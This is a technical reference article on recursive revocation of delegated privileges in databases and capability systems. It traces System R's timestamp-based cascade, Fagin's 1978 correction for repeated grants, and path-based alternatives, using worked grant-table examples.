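# Recursive revocation of delegated privileges in databases, role-based systems and AI agents

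## The problem of taking back a privilege that has been passed on

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to a resource, such as read a file or add rows to a table. In many systems, the owner of a resource starts with every right to it and can share those rights, and can also let the recipients share them further. This creates chains that may reach users the owner has never heard of. When someone in the middle of a chain loses a right, one way to deal with the rest of the chain is recursive revocation, which also removes the right from everyone who got it through that person, unless they also have it from another source.

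The problem took its classic form in relational databases, which keep data in tables. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) described the scheme for System R, a database system IBM was then developing. According to the paper, other systems of the time let either a central administrator or an object's creator grant access. System R had no such administrator. The creator of a table could grant others the right to read it, to insert, change or delete rows, or to drop the table, and could also let them pass that right on. Revocation complicated the design considerably, because the system had to record who had given each right to whom and deal with everyone to whom the right had been passed on.

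### Three parties and one revocation

Suppose A owns a table. A lets B read it and pass that right on, and B lets C read it. A then revokes B's right but gives no instruction about C's.

C could lose the right along with B, or keep it with the records changed to show A as the giver. C could also keep it with B still recorded as the giver, although B no longer has any right to the table. Or the system could reject A's command until somebody has dealt with C's right.

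Whether A should delete the grants B has made or leave them in place depends on why A is revoking B's privilege. Two reasons recur in the literature, and *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (Cramer and Casini, 2017) gives both. It makes sense to leave B's earlier grants in place if B is an employee moving to another position in the company, but to delete them if B has abused the right and A now distrusts B.

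In the first case, B's decision to admit C was presumably sound when B made it, and C still has work to do. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) describes the disruption when an organization revokes a user's privileges recursively after an ordinary event such as a promotion. The revocation deletes every grant the user made and every grant by others that relied on those, and somebody then has to reissue them all. In the meantime, application programs that depended on the deleted grants stop being valid. In the second case, B's judgment is in doubt. C might be an accomplice, or might be B under another account, so a revocation that spares C could achieve very little.

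In a system where only the giver of a right can take it back, leaving C's right in place with B as the recorded giver means that nobody can revoke it once B has no standing. Bertino and colleagues rule this out by requiring every grant to trace back to the owner, which guarantees that somebody can always revoke it. Refusing the command protects A from cutting off users by accident, but it also keeps B's access alive while A deals with C's right, which is a problem if B is abusing that access.

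A revoke command normally doesn't include a reason. So either the system applies the same rule to an employee who was promoted and one who abused the privilege, or the person revoking has to choose the rule. Bertino and colleagues argued for letting that person choose. *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023), a much later work on access-control logic, still starts from the premise that different reasons call for different treatment of the delegation chain.

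Revocation affects only future access. Griffiths and Wade explicitly exclude the case in which an authorized user copies data into another table that unauthorized people can read, and no revocation rule undoes such copying.

### Terms

Papers on the subject use several vocabularies. Users and processes are "principals" in some and "subjects" in others, and many authors write "authorization" for a grant. One set of terms covers nearly all of them, with A, B, C and a table T as the illustration:

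| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | Permission to perform one kind of action on one object | Reading table T |
| Owner, or source of authority | The party from whom all grants on an object ultimately come | A, who created T |
| Grant | A record that one party gave another a privilege on an object | "A gave B the right to read T" |
| Grantor | The party that gives a privilege | A, when A lets B read T |
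| Grantee | The party that receives a privilege | B, when A lets B read T |
| Grant option | Permission to pass a received privilege on to others | B has it, so B can let C read T |
| Grant graph | A diagram with parties as nodes and grants as arrows | A → B → C |
| Supporting grant | A grant, with grant option, that entitles its holder to make a further grant | A's grant to B supports B's grant to C |
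| Role | A named set of privileges, which users get through assignment to the role | Every user with the role "payroll clerk" can read the salary table |

A user holds the grant option separately for each privilege. Griffiths and Wade show this with a user X who has two grantors. A, the owner, gives B the rights to read and to insert, both with grant option. A also gives X the right to read, with grant option. B then gives X both rights without grant option. X can now read and insert but can pass on only the right to read, since the right to insert came from B alone. B may not know that X can pass on any right. Grantors see their own grants, and the full graph can differ considerably from what any of them intended.

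Ambrossio (2017), in *Non-Monotonic Logics for Access Control*, contrasts ownership-based control, where the owner of a resource decides who has which rights to it, with role-based control, where each role has a predefined set of privileges and users get them by being assigned the role. In a role-based system with delegation, a user may pass on a role along with its whole set of privileges.

### Revocation and denial

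Revoking a right takes away something a person already has. Ambrossio explains that a denial, by contrast, can come before the person has the right, and it should stop other people from effectively granting it.

A system that refuses access to anyone without a grant still needs explicit denials if some users must never gain access, because the absence of a grant does not prevent a later one. Bertino and colleagues identified this as a major problem with most database systems of the time, which had no such denials. Suppose that user X must never see a certain table. X has no grant on it, so the system currently refuses X access. But several users may hold the privilege with grant option, and any one of them can give it to X later, perhaps by mistake. A revocation that merely deletes a grant has the same weakness, since its target could receive the privilege again at any time.

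Systems that offer denials usually store them as negative authorizations, which are explicit records that override or block positive grants while in force. *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, by Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who distrusts Bob and wants to do all she can to keep him away from a file. She issues a negative authorization against him, so Bob cannot open the file even if someone she allowed to share it later grants him access. Cramer and Casini point out that a negative authorization works as a revocation if the user already holds the right, and as a denial if the user does not yet hold it.

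### An example with eight grants

A chain of three parties is too short to show how the proposed rules differ, because C has only one possible source for the right. Bertino and colleagues use a slightly larger example, with one privilege, select (the right to read rows), on one table, T. They write each grant as a record of six items: the grantee, the privilege, the table, the time, the grantor, and whether the grant option is included. The record ⟨B, select, T, 20, A, yes⟩ means that at time 20, A gave B the right to read T and to pass that right on.

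User A creates T at time 10, and the system makes the first grant, to A as owner. Seven more grants follow, and all eight carry the grant option.

| Time | Grantor | Grantee | Supporting grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | the system | A | none needed |
| 20 | A | B | system to A (10) |
| 30 | A | C | system to A (10) |
| 40 | B | D | A to B (20) |
| 50 | D | E | B to D (40) |
| 60 | C | D | A to C (30) |
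| 70 | D | F | B to D (40), C to D (60) |
| 80 | E | G | D to E (50) |

The last column follows their definition of support. One grant supports another if its grantee is the other's grantor, both concern the same privilege on the same table, it carries the grant option, and it was made earlier. E and F differ because of the last condition. When D granted the privilege to E at time 50, D held it only from B. By the time D granted it to F at time 70, D also held it from C.

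*Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, 2019) defines having a permission in terms of a rooted delegation chain, a sequence of parties that begins with the source of authority and ends with the party in question. Each party must have made a positive grant to the next, and every grant except the last must confer the power to make the one that follows. The definition ignores when the grants were made, so A, C, D, E is a valid chain for E even though C's grant to D came ten units after D's grant to E. The definition by Bertino and colleagues excludes that chain, which means that every valid chain to E runs through B.

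Suppose B now revokes D's right to read T. What should happen to D, E, F and G? D still has a grant from C. D granted the right to E before C's grant existed, but could use C's grant to give E the right again a minute later. F's right traces back to both B and C. G got the right from E in good faith and has had no dealings with B or D.

B's reason matters here as much as A's did in the smaller case. If D has only changed jobs, cutting off E and G seems needlessly disruptive. If B has caught D giving outsiders access, letting F keep access because C also trusted D seems odd, since C may not know what D did.

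### What a revocation rule has to settle

Any revocation rule has to specify who else loses the right. When B revokes D, the candidates are E, F and G. The System R rule removes the grants that the revocation leaves without support, but an owner may have good reason to keep them even after losing trust in the grantee. Ambrossio describes a user who is about to leave for a rival company. The revoker no longer trusts him with files or new grants, but he never misused his rights, so the grants he made earlier can stand. This case falls between the two standard reasons, and it suggests that whether the people downstream keep the right should depend on whether the revoker trusts the grantee's earlier decisions, which is separate from trusting the grantee now.

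A rule also has to specify whether a revocation cancels grants from other people. D also has the right from C, so after B revokes its grant, D may still be able to read everything it could before. The revoker may want this outcome. In another of Ambrossio's scenarios, a user reviews her old grants and finds one to somebody she does not remember. She has no reason to trust or distrust him, so she withdraws her own grant and leaves other people's alone. If she had caught him leaking information to a third party, she would want to revoke those grants too. It is less clear whether she should have that power. In the example, B has no authority over C, whose right comes directly from A, whereas every grant D has received depends on A. A rule could therefore let A, but not B, override C's grant. Finding the other grants also takes work. Sybase, a database vendor, tells administrators in its documentation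 to identify everyone who received a permission directly or indirectly from a grantee before revoking it, and its example includes a user, Joe, who has the same permission from two people.

Revocations also differ in whether their effect lasts. After B revokes D's privilege, C or anyone else with the grant option could grant it to D again. After a leak, that would defeat the purpose, but Ambrossio also describes a case where the revoker would welcome a new grant. A user hears a rumor that a colleague has taken a bribe and does not know whether it is true. She revokes his rights, tells the other users why, and trusts them to restore the rights only if they know the rumor to be false. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) formally classifies revocations along these three dimensions: who else loses the right, whether other grants count, and whether the effect lasts.

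Rules also differ on who may revoke. In System R, grantors can revoke only what they themselves granted. Although A owns T, A cannot revoke D's right directly and has to act through B and C. A proposal for XACML, the access policy language of the standards organization OASIS, would instead let people revoke any policy that they would have had the power to create, according to a summary on an OASIS mailing list. The motive is again that people change jobs, and an administrator who takes over a set of duties should be able to manage the policies that belong to them, including those that a predecessor issued. Under the System R restriction, if B leaves the company without revoking D's right, A can remove B's grant to D only by revoking B's own right. Under a cascading rule, this also removes any other grants that rested on B's right alone.

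## System R in 1976 and its timestamp rule

Griffiths and Wade criticized the database systems of their day for relying on a central administrator or on each object's creator. They also objected that many of these systems used passwords, which an intruder can guess, and that many could not limit access according to the data itself, for instance to the rows about one department. They assumed that the login procedure identifies the user correctly, and their own scheme then determines access from a stored record of grants.

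A user shares a table with the GRANT command, which names the privileges, the table and the recipients. The grantor can list specific privileges, grant all of them, or grant all except some. The recipient can be PUBLIC, meaning every user of the database. Adding WITH GRANT OPTION lets recipients grant the privileges to others.

If a grantor names more privileges than he can pass on, the system grants those he holds with the grant option and ignores the rest. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Griffith-Wade Scheme* give an example. A, who created a table, grants B the rights to read and insert, with grant option. B then grants X the rights to read and delete, but X gets only the right to read. If B had issued that command before A's, X would have received nothing.

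A grantor takes privileges back with REVOKE, which also names privileges, a table and users. Suppose A has granted X the rights to read, insert and update a table, and B has granted X the rights to read and update it. If A then revokes insert and update, X loses only the right to insert. X can still read because A did not revoke that right, and can still update because B granted it too.

### Revocation as if the grant had never happened

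Griffiths and Wade define revocation by its end state. Let G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ be all the grants of one privilege on one table, in the order users made them. If a grantor then revokes Gᵢ, the authorization tables must end up exactly as they would have been if users had issued every grant except Gᵢ.

The cascade follows from this definition. Suppose A creates a table and grants X all rights with grant option, X grants all rights to Y, and A then revokes X's rights. Replaying the commands without A's grant leaves only X's grant to Y, which fails because X has no rights to give. Y must therefore end up with nothing.

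The replay covers only the commands that people typed. If A had never granted X the privilege, X might have asked somebody else for it and still granted it to Y, but the definition does not account for this. It also treats every revoked grant as a mistake from the beginning, which fits a grantee who abused the privilege better than one who changed jobs.

### The SYSAUTH table and the algorithm

System R records grants in a table called SYSAUTH. If a user may update only some of a table's columns, a second table, SYSCOLAUTH, lists them. If nobody revoked anything, SYSAUTH would need at most two rows for each user of each table, one for the privileges that the user can pass on and one for the others. Each row would contain a yes or a no for every privilege.

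If A and B have both given X the right to read a table and A revokes its grant, a plain "yes" in X's row doesn't show that B's grant remains. SYSAUTH therefore has to record the grantor, which takes up to two rows for each combination of grantee, table and grantor.

Griffiths and Wade also replace each "yes" with the grant's timestamp and each "no" with a zero. The timestamps can come from a clock or a counter, as long as they increase and no two GRANT commands share one.

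To revoke a privilege that a grantor gave to a grantee, the system does the following:

1. It sets the privilege to zero in the row for that grantee, table and grantor.
2. It looks up the grantee's remaining grants of the same privilege on the same table, counting only those with the grant option, and takes the earliest timestamp among them. Call this time *m*. If the grantee has no such grant left, *m* is the current time.
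3. It finds every grant of the privilege that the grantee made before *m*, and revokes each one by the same procedure, starting again at step 1.

If the grantee has no other source for the privilege, *m* is the current time. All of the grantee's grants are earlier than that, so System R revokes them all. Otherwise, it revokes only the grants made before the grantee received the privilege from the other source.

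The paper's own example has three grantors. A, B and C each grant X some privileges on a table of employees, all with grant option, and X grants privileges to Y. SYSAUTH then contains these rows:

| User | Grantor | Read | Insert | Delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | A | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| X | B | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Y | X | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| X | C | 30 | 0 | 30 |

At time 35, B revokes everything it gave X, and the system removes the second row. It then compares X's remaining sources with X's grant to Y, one privilege at a time. A (at 15) and C (at 30) both gave X the right to read. The earlier grant, at 15, came before X's grant to Y at 25, so Y can still read. A's grant at 15 also included the right to insert, so Y keeps that too. But X's only remaining source for the right to delete is C, whose grant at 30 came after X's grant to Y, so Y loses that right.

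X still has the right to delete and could grant it to Y again at time 36. If C had granted X the right at time 24 instead of 30, Y would have lost nothing.

The example also shows why the system trims an excessive grant instead of rejecting it. Without B's grant, X would have had only the read and insert privileges at time 25, but X's command to Y named all three. If the system had rejected such commands, the replay would have left Y with nothing, and B's revocation would have taken from Y two privileges that A's grant could support.

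A simpler algorithm would stop the cascade whenever the grantee still has the privilege from somebody else. Griffiths and Wade reject it because it fails when users have granted a privilege to each other in a circle. It would also give the wrong answer here, since Y would keep the right to delete. They want to know whether a path of grants still leads back from the grantee to the table's creator. With timestamps, the system doesn't have to trace that path, because each surviving grant depends on an older one, and a finite series of ever older grants has to end with the creator.

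### The eight grants under this rule

In the example from Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, B grants D the right to read table T at time 40, and C grants D the same right at time 60. D grants it to E at time 50 and to F at time 70, and E grants it to G at time 80. B then revokes its grant to D, say at time 90.

| Grant deleted | Earliest source its grantee has left | Grants that must follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
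| B to D (40) | C's grant, at 60 | D to E (50) |
| D to E (50) | none | E to G (80) |
| E to G (80) | none | none |

D's grant to F survives because D made it at time 70, after receiving the right from C. So E and G lose the right, while D and F keep it. Bertino and colleagues give the same result.

If B wanted to keep D away from the table, the revocation fails, and the two people who do lose the right never dealt with B. This is correct under the definition, because B's grant made no difference to D's access once C had made its own.

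If C revokes D's right instead, nobody else is affected, because D still has B's grant at 40 and made both of its own grants after that. B and C gave D the same privilege on the same terms, but B's revocation cuts off two people further down only because B granted it first.

The definition by Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum does not depend on when grants were made, so E and G would also keep the right under it. The SQL standard later changed this rule to a test of whether a chain of grants still reaches the holder, although the Purdue University slides describe the grant and revoke mechanism as essentially unchanged in today's databases.

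### Labeled grants

Griffiths and Wade were not entirely happy with the role of timing. In their example, A gives X a privilege at time 5, B gives X the same privilege at time 10, and X grants it to Y at time 15. If A revokes, Y keeps the privilege, because B's grant came before X's grant to Y. But A may have given X the privilege so that X could pass it on to Y. A, X and Y might be three levels of management, or Y might be a program at the end of a pipeline that A set up. A would then expect Y to lose the privilege too.

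B's grant has taken this control away from A, who may not know that the grant exists. A can't predict what will happen to Y, because A can't see what other grants X holds. Griffiths and Wade call this "unattractive but acceptable" if A doesn't care whether Y keeps the privilege. They add an optional label for a grantor who does care.

A can grant the privilege to X with the label L1, and X can then grant it to Y with the same label. When A revokes the L1 grant, the system also revokes every grant that X made under L1, and continues down the chain. It does so even if X holds the same privilege from B, unless X has also received an L1 grant from an independent source.

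In the eight-grant example, B could have labeled its grant to D, and D could have used the same label when it granted the right to F. B's revocation would then end D's grant to F, even though C's earlier grant to D could support it. D would keep the right it received from C.

Labels work only if intermediate grantors cooperate. In the syntax that Griffiths and Wade propose, X chooses the label for the grant to Y, and no stated rule requires X to use A's. If X omits the label, the timestamp rule applies and B's grant protects Y. Even if X uses A's label, X still has the privilege from B after A revokes and can grant it to Y again. A label therefore suits A's management chain or pipeline, where X has no reason to work against A, but is much less useful to a grantor who suspects that X is giving access to outsiders.

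### Revocation in early capability systems

Griffiths and Wade took the idea of labels from capability systems. A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and carries a set of privileges to use it. A program that holds one can copy it and pass the copy to other programs. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis, explained why such copying makes revocation difficult. Suppose program A gives program B a capability for a file, and A's owner later decides that B should have fewer privileges. A can send B a weaker capability, but B still has the first one and may have passed copies to programs unknown to A, so with plain copying nobody can take a privilege back.

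Redell considered several remedies. A could place a caretaker program in front of the file and let B call only the caretaker, which would refuse requests once A told it to. But calling another program on every access could take far more work than the access itself. The system could also mark a capability as not copyable, but then B could not even pass it as a parameter when calling another program, which would make the capability nearly useless.

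Another possibility was to let the file's owner revoke capabilities. The owner can invalidate every capability for the file at once by changing the file's internal identifier, but revoking only some of them is much harder. In Redell's illustration, which has the same structure as the eight-grant example, D has received one capability from B and another from C. Revoking B's capability should also invalidate the one D received from B, but not the one from C. To do this, the owner would have to know a great deal about what other programs had done with their capabilities.

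The remedy that came closest used indirection. A stores its capability in a small piece of memory, a link, and gives B a token that works only through that link. A can later weaken the capability in the link or destroy the link. If B passes access on in the same way, the links form a chain, and a program at the end of it gets only the privileges that every link allows. Anyone who passed on access can therefore revoke it. Redell objected that the scheme creates large numbers of tiny memory segments and that a user could build a circular chain that sends the system into an endless loop.

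The thesis instead builds revocation into the lowest level of the system, using what Redell calls a family tree. The first capability for an object is the root. Each revocable copy becomes a child of the capability from which somebody copied it, and revoking privileges from a capability removes them from all its descendants. (A second kind of copy shares its original's place in the tree, so that a program can move a capability without losing the power to revoke its descendants.)

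Redell derived this behavior from a requirement much like the one Griffiths and Wade adopted two years later. Under this requirement, copying a capability and then revoking some of its privileges should have the same result as removing those privileges first and then copying it. Revocation does not undo anything the recipient has already done with the privilege. In their acknowledgments, Griffiths and Wade thank Redell for discussions.

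The main difference is that a capability in Redell's tree has exactly one parent. In System R, D's grant to F stands as long as D still holds a grant from either B or C that predates it. In Redell's system, D holds two separate capabilities and has to copy one of them for F. If B later revokes, F keeps access only if D copied the capability from C. D makes that choice when granting access, and a System R user can make a similar choice with a label.

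Other designers of capability systems worked on the same problem. *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, by Cohen and Jefferson, lists revocation among the well-known protection problems for which Hydra supplied mechanisms. In *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities*, Gligor (1979) proposed a propagation graph, a record of who had copied a capability to whom. SYSAUTH keeps this information in one table, whereas Gligor's graph is stored in memory areas associated with the programs that make the copies. Those programs cannot access the graph, and the operating system updates it in parallel as they run.

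The idea that capabilities are irrevocable still persisted. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) listed it among three common misconceptions about capability systems and blamed differing interpretations of the capability model. Redell's thesis largely supports them, because its pessimistic conclusion concerns plain copying, and the caretaker already provides a way around that without changing the capabilities.

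### Views

A revocation in System R can also destroy views. A view is a stored query that users can treat as a table, such as the names and salaries of everyone in the toy department, or the average salary in each department. The system computes the view's rows from the underlying tables whenever somebody uses it. System R uses views to give users access to only part of a table. For example, the owner of the employee table can define a view of one department and grant a manager the right to read it, and the manager needs no right to the table itself.

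This works because the system evaluates a view with the privileges of the person who defined it. Someone who can only read a table gets a read-only view of it, and someone who defines a view over several tables gets only the privileges he has on all of them. He can grant others a privilege on the view only if he has that privilege with the grant option on every underlying table.

If the definer of a view loses access to the underlying table, the system deletes the view, all grants on it, and all views built on top of it. Otherwise, users of the view could go on reading the table through someone who no longer has access to it. Griffiths and Wade extend their definition of revocation to cover this case. After a revocation, the state must be what it would have been if the grant had never occurred, and without the grant the definer could not have created the view. If the definer loses only some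 privileges on the table, the system recalculates his privileges on the view.

Suppose that in the eight-grant example E defined a view of table T at time 85 and let another user, H, read it. When B revokes D's right, E loses the right to read T and the system drops the view. H then loses access to the view, even though H never had a right to T and is not in that table's grant graph.

The timestamps apply to views too. The system keeps a view only if its definer still has a source for the underlying table that predates the view. If D had defined a view of T at time 55, the system would have to drop it after B's revocation, since D's remaining source dates from 60. D could read T throughout and could immediately define the same view again. The paper is not quite consistent on this point, because it later states that the system drops an affected view only if the definer has no privileges left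 on the table. Taken by itself, that statement implies that the system would keep D's view.

### The delay until the end of a transaction

Privileges can change at any time, so the system cannot check them only once, when it compiles a program. To catch every change, it would have to check before every action on a table, which is wasteful when users access tables constantly and rarely revoke privileges. As a compromise, Griffiths and Wade have the system check once per transaction, which is a series of commands that it treats as a single unit.

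When a user first accesses a table within a transaction, the system checks whether the user created it and, if not, consults SYSAUTH. It then keeps in memory a summary of the user's privileges on that table and uses it for the rest of the transaction. A revocation after the first check does not affect that user until the transaction ends.

So if E has already read a row of T in a transaction when B revokes D's right, E can keep reading T until the transaction ends. If E has started the transaction but not yet accessed T, E's first attempt to do so fails. The summary covers all of a user's privileges on the table, so a user who has only read from it before a revocation could presumably still insert rows afterward.

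Such a delay hardly matters when an employee is changing jobs. It matters more when the grantor is trying to stop somebody who is copying or deleting data at that moment, and the paper sets no limit on how long a transaction may last. With Redell's links, the system follows the chain at every access, so cutting a link takes effect at the next access, but Redell feared that following the chain so often could add prohibitive overhead.

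## Cycles, repeated grants and Fagin's correction of 1978

Griffiths and Wade rejected the simple rule that stops a cascade as soon as the grantee has another source. That rule fails with only three users. Suppose A owns a table and grants X the right to read it, X grants the right to Y, and Y grants it back to X, all with the grant option. A then revokes X's right.

X still has a grant from Y, so under the simple rule the revocation stops there, and Y keeps the grant from X. X and Y now keep each other authorized, although no chain connects either of them to A. A cannot fix this with another REVOKE, because A never granted Y anything and has already withdrawn its only grant to X. Two users who expect to lose access could set this up with a single extra command. Griffiths and Wade considered such collusion and list protection against it among the results of their algorithm.

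The simple rule fails because it uses too little information. X's row for Y's grant is the same whether Y got the privilege from X or from A.

### How timestamps break the circle

Griffiths and Wade trace a slightly larger case, in which X also grants the privilege to a fourth user, Z. Let A grant to X at time 5, X to Y at 10, Y back to X at 15, and X to Z at 20. When A revokes, the algorithm makes three passes:

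| Pass | Grant deleted | Earliest source its grantee has left | Grants that must follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A to X (5) | Y's grant, at 15 | X to Y (10) |
| 2 | X to Y (10) | none | Y to X (15) |
| 3 | Y to X (15) | none | X to Z (20) |

On the first pass, X's grant to Z survives because Y had already granted the right to X. X's grant to Y is revoked because X made it five time units before Y's grant to X. Y now has no source for the right, so Y's grant to X is revoked too. By the third pass, X no longer holds the right, so Z loses it too.

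The same thing happens with a circle of any size. Grant times cannot keep increasing all the way around a circle, so at least one user in it made a grant before receiving the one that would have to support it. Once the circle loses its outside support, the cascade revokes that user's grant and then the others in turn.

The printed procedure skips zeros when it looks for a user's remaining sources, but not when it looks for grants to revoke. An implementation has to skip them in both places or delete the emptied rows. Otherwise, the third pass would revoke X's grant to Y again, and the procedure would loop forever.

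### What makes a second source independent

Griffiths and Wade let a user X keep a revoked privilege if X also has it from an "independent source". They explain the term by tracing every chain of grants from X back to the table's creator. X should lose the privilege if all the chains pass through the revoker, and keep it otherwise.

Taken literally, this wording contradicts their definition of revocation. In the eight-grant example, D can read table T through grants from B and C, who both got the right from A. Suppose A had also granted D the right directly, at time 35, and now revokes that grant. A owns the table, so every chain to D begins with A, and under the literal wording D would lose the right. The definition lets D keep it, because D would still have the right from B and C if A had never made the direct grant. The algorithm also lets D keep it, since it finds B's grant at time 40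 and stops. The wording works if the chain has to avoid the revoked grant instead of the revoking user.

Revoking the direct grant alone therefore doesn't shut D out, and A would still have to act through B and C.

Goldberg and Orooji proposed a different arrangement in *Independent Revocation Of Access Rights In Database-Management Systems* (1989) and followed it with *A symmetrical approach to granting and revoking access rights in database management systems* (1990). The later title suggests a power to revoke that mirrors the power to grant. Under a rule of that kind, B could cancel C's grant to D, since B could have made the same grant. That would help a grantor who has caught D leaking data. But C could also cancel B's grants, and either could undo the other's work by mistake.

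### Two identical grants

A grantor can issue the same grant more than once. According to slides from Purdue University, a single REVOKE then removes all the copies. Each SYSAUTH row can store only one timestamp per privilege, so the system has to choose which grant's time to keep.

Griffiths and Wade thought it was clear that the system should keep the earlier time and ignore the repeated grant, since keeping the later time could cause a future revocation to remove legitimate grants. The repeated grant gives the grantee no new privilege, but it can have a basis that the original lacked if the grantor acquired another source of the privilege between the two grants.

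Ronald Fagin, also at IBM, published a correction in 1978 titled *On an Authorization Mechanism*. He showed by example that the original mechanism could prevent a user from exercising or granting a privilege the user should have. The following sequence produces the fault. A owns the table, and every grant carries the grant option.

| Time | Grant |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | A to B |
| 7 | A to C |
| 10 | B to X |
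| 20 | C to B |
| 30 | B to X again |

A now revokes B's right. B's only remaining source is C's grant at time 20, so the system revokes every grant that B made before time 20. SYSAUTH lists the time of B's grant to X as 10, so the system deletes that grant and X loses the right.

If the commands are replayed without A's grant to B, B's first grant to X fails at time 10 because B does not yet have the privilege. At time 20, B gets the privilege from C, who has it from A, so B's second grant to X succeeds at time 30. X should therefore still have the privilege, and System R's result contradicts its own definition.

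B can restore X's right by granting it a third time, but B first has to find out that X has lost it. If X had passed the right on to others after time 30, they would have lost it too, and X would have to grant it to them again.

### Why the later timestamp doesn't work either

Keeping the time of the latest grant would let X keep the right in this case, but it causes other errors. Suppose X also granted the right to Y at time 15, between B's two grants. In a replay without A's grant to B, X does not hold the right at time 15 and cannot grant it, so Y should end up without it.

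If SYSAUTH contains only the later time, 30, B's grant to X appears to be newer than C's grant to B. The cascade stops at B and never examines X's grants. Y keeps the right, although X's only remaining source is fifteen units younger than X's grant to Y. The results after A revokes B's right are:

| Times kept for B's grants to X | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the earlier (10) | loses the right | loses the right |
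| Only the later (30) | keeps the right | keeps the right |
| Both | keeps the right | loses the right |
| Replay without A's grant to B | keeps the right | loses the right |

Using the later time can also remove too much, as Griffiths and Wade feared. Suppose A had granted X the right directly at time 12 and then revoked only that grant, leaving B's right in place. X's remaining source would be dated time 30, so the system would revoke the grant X made to Y at time 15, even though B's first grant to X, at time 10, was still valid and enough to support it.

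If the system keeps only one of the two timestamps, the earlier one is safer. A grant kept under its earlier time has support from that time on, so the original mechanism may take access away from people who should have kept it, but it never leaves anyone with access they shouldn't have. With the later time, the system can make both mistakes.

### Several arrows between the same two users

Fagin corrected this by recording every grant. The original grant graph has one type of arrow for grants with the grant option and another for grants without it. It allows at most one arrow of each type from one user to another, while Fagin allowed any number. In the example, two arrows lead from B to X, one for time 10 and one for time 30. After A's revocation, the system deletes the arrow for time 10 and keeps the one for time 30. X's grant to Y at time 15 is earlier than X's remaining source, so the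 system deletes that grant too.

This requires distinguishing a direct revocation from a cascade, which the original procedure did not need to do. When B issues a REVOKE command against X, the system should delete all of B's identical grants to X, but when a cascade reaches B, the system should delete only those that have lost their support. The 1976 procedure handles both cases by setting the same entry in SYSAUTH to zero, which works only if that entry represents a single grant.

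Bertino and colleagues built this into their 1997 model, which treats each grant as a separate record with its own timestamp. One user may have granted another the same privilege more than once, so a revocation can directly remove several records. The cascade then removes any other records that no longer belong to a valid chain.

Fagin also proved the repaired mechanism correct, and Bertino, Bettini and colleagues (1996), in *A Decentralized Temporal Authorization Model*, credit him with the formal definition of recursive revocation. The repair agrees with the replay definition because both apply the same condition to each grant. In a replay, a grant succeeds if its grantor is the owner or has already received the privilege, with the grant option, through an earlier successful grant. The cascade keeps a grant if its grantor is the owner or has an earlier surviving grant with the grant option.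 If the replay and the cascade agree on all the grants older than a given one, they must agree on that one too, so they agree on every grant.

With only one timestamp for each pair of users, this reasoning fails at time 30, because the replay includes a command from B to X at that time and SYSAUTH has no record of it.

Correctness here means only that the system carries out the definition faithfully, so A may still be surprised to find that X has access.

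### Records that can never make a difference

Keeping every grant makes the table grow with each repetition, and some of the extra records are useless. If the owner grants B a privilege at time 5 and again at time 40, the second grant will never matter. The owner cannot lose the privilege, so the first grant stands until the owner revokes the privilege from B, which removes both grants.

Y's grant back to X in the circular example is also useless. When Y made it, at time 15, every chain of grants to Y ran through X, so it could support a grant by X only if X had the privilege before time 15, and in that case X doesn't need Y's grant. The grant stays useless even if Y later receives the privilege from somebody else, because a later source can't support a grant made at time 15.

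B's repeated grant to X at time 30, by contrast, mattered a great deal. To save space, a system therefore has to separate useful repetitions from useless ones. Weems (1990) examined superfluous records in *Redundant information in an authorization mechanism*. Removing all of them is an NP-complete problem, so no known method handles every case in a reasonable time as the number of grants grows.

Deciding whether a record is useful is hard because the answer depends on every combination of future revocations, even though checking whether one grant supports another takes only a comparison of two times. B's grant at time 30 matters only if some set of revocations could leave B with a source from between 10 and 30 and none from before 10. To find such a set, the system would have to look for a route of grants from A to B that visits nobody twice and could not have brought B the privilege before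 time 10. If users have repeated their grants to one another many times, the only route slow enough may be one that passes through every user exactly once. Deciding whether a network contains such a route is a standard NP-complete problem.

Despite this, Fagin's repair is still practical. A system can delete the obviously useless records, such as repeated grants by the owner, and keep the rest. By definition, a useless record never changes who has access, so keeping one only takes up storage and adds some search time.

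### Support in time order and support by any path

The test that Bertino and colleagues apply, an unbroken chain from the owner in time order, is the replay definition in another form.

The same test works for grants that expire. In their 1996 model, Bertino and colleagues give each grant a period of validity and require a time-ordered chain of support at every moment of that period. In one example, Ann lets Bob read an object from time 50 to 200, Ellen lets him read it from 80 to 150, and Bob lets Chris read it from 55 to 180. Ann then revokes her grant from time 60 onward. Bob can still authorize others from 50 to 59 under Ann's grant and from 80 to 150 under Ellen's. Chris's grant therefore splits into two parts, from 55 to 59 and from 80 to 150, and Chris loses only the periods that neither Ann's nor Ellen's grant covers.

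Another test, called the "fundamental rule" in Harvey Mudd College lecture slides, does not depend on the order of the grants. A user has a privilege as long as some path in the grant graph leads from the privilege's origin to that user. After a revocation, the system deletes the arrow for the revoked grant and then removes every privilege that is no longer reachable from an owner.

This test also handles cycles. In the original three-user case, after A revokes X's right, X and Y still point to each other, but no path leads from A to either of them, so both lose the right. The test also avoids Fagin's problem, because without timestamps a second arrow from B to X adds nothing to the first, and the system doesn't have to choose between them.

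Every chain in time order is also a path, so the path test never removes a right that the time-ordered test would keep. The tests differ when a user still has a path from the owner, but every path includes a grant made earlier than the one preceding it on the path. This cannot happen if each user has only one source, because a revocation then leaves no other path to anyone below it.

In the example with B's two grants to X, the tests give different results for Y. After A revokes its grant to B, a path still runs from A through C, B and X to Y, so Y keeps the right under the path test. Y loses it under the time-ordered test because X granted Y the right at time 15, before C had given B anything.

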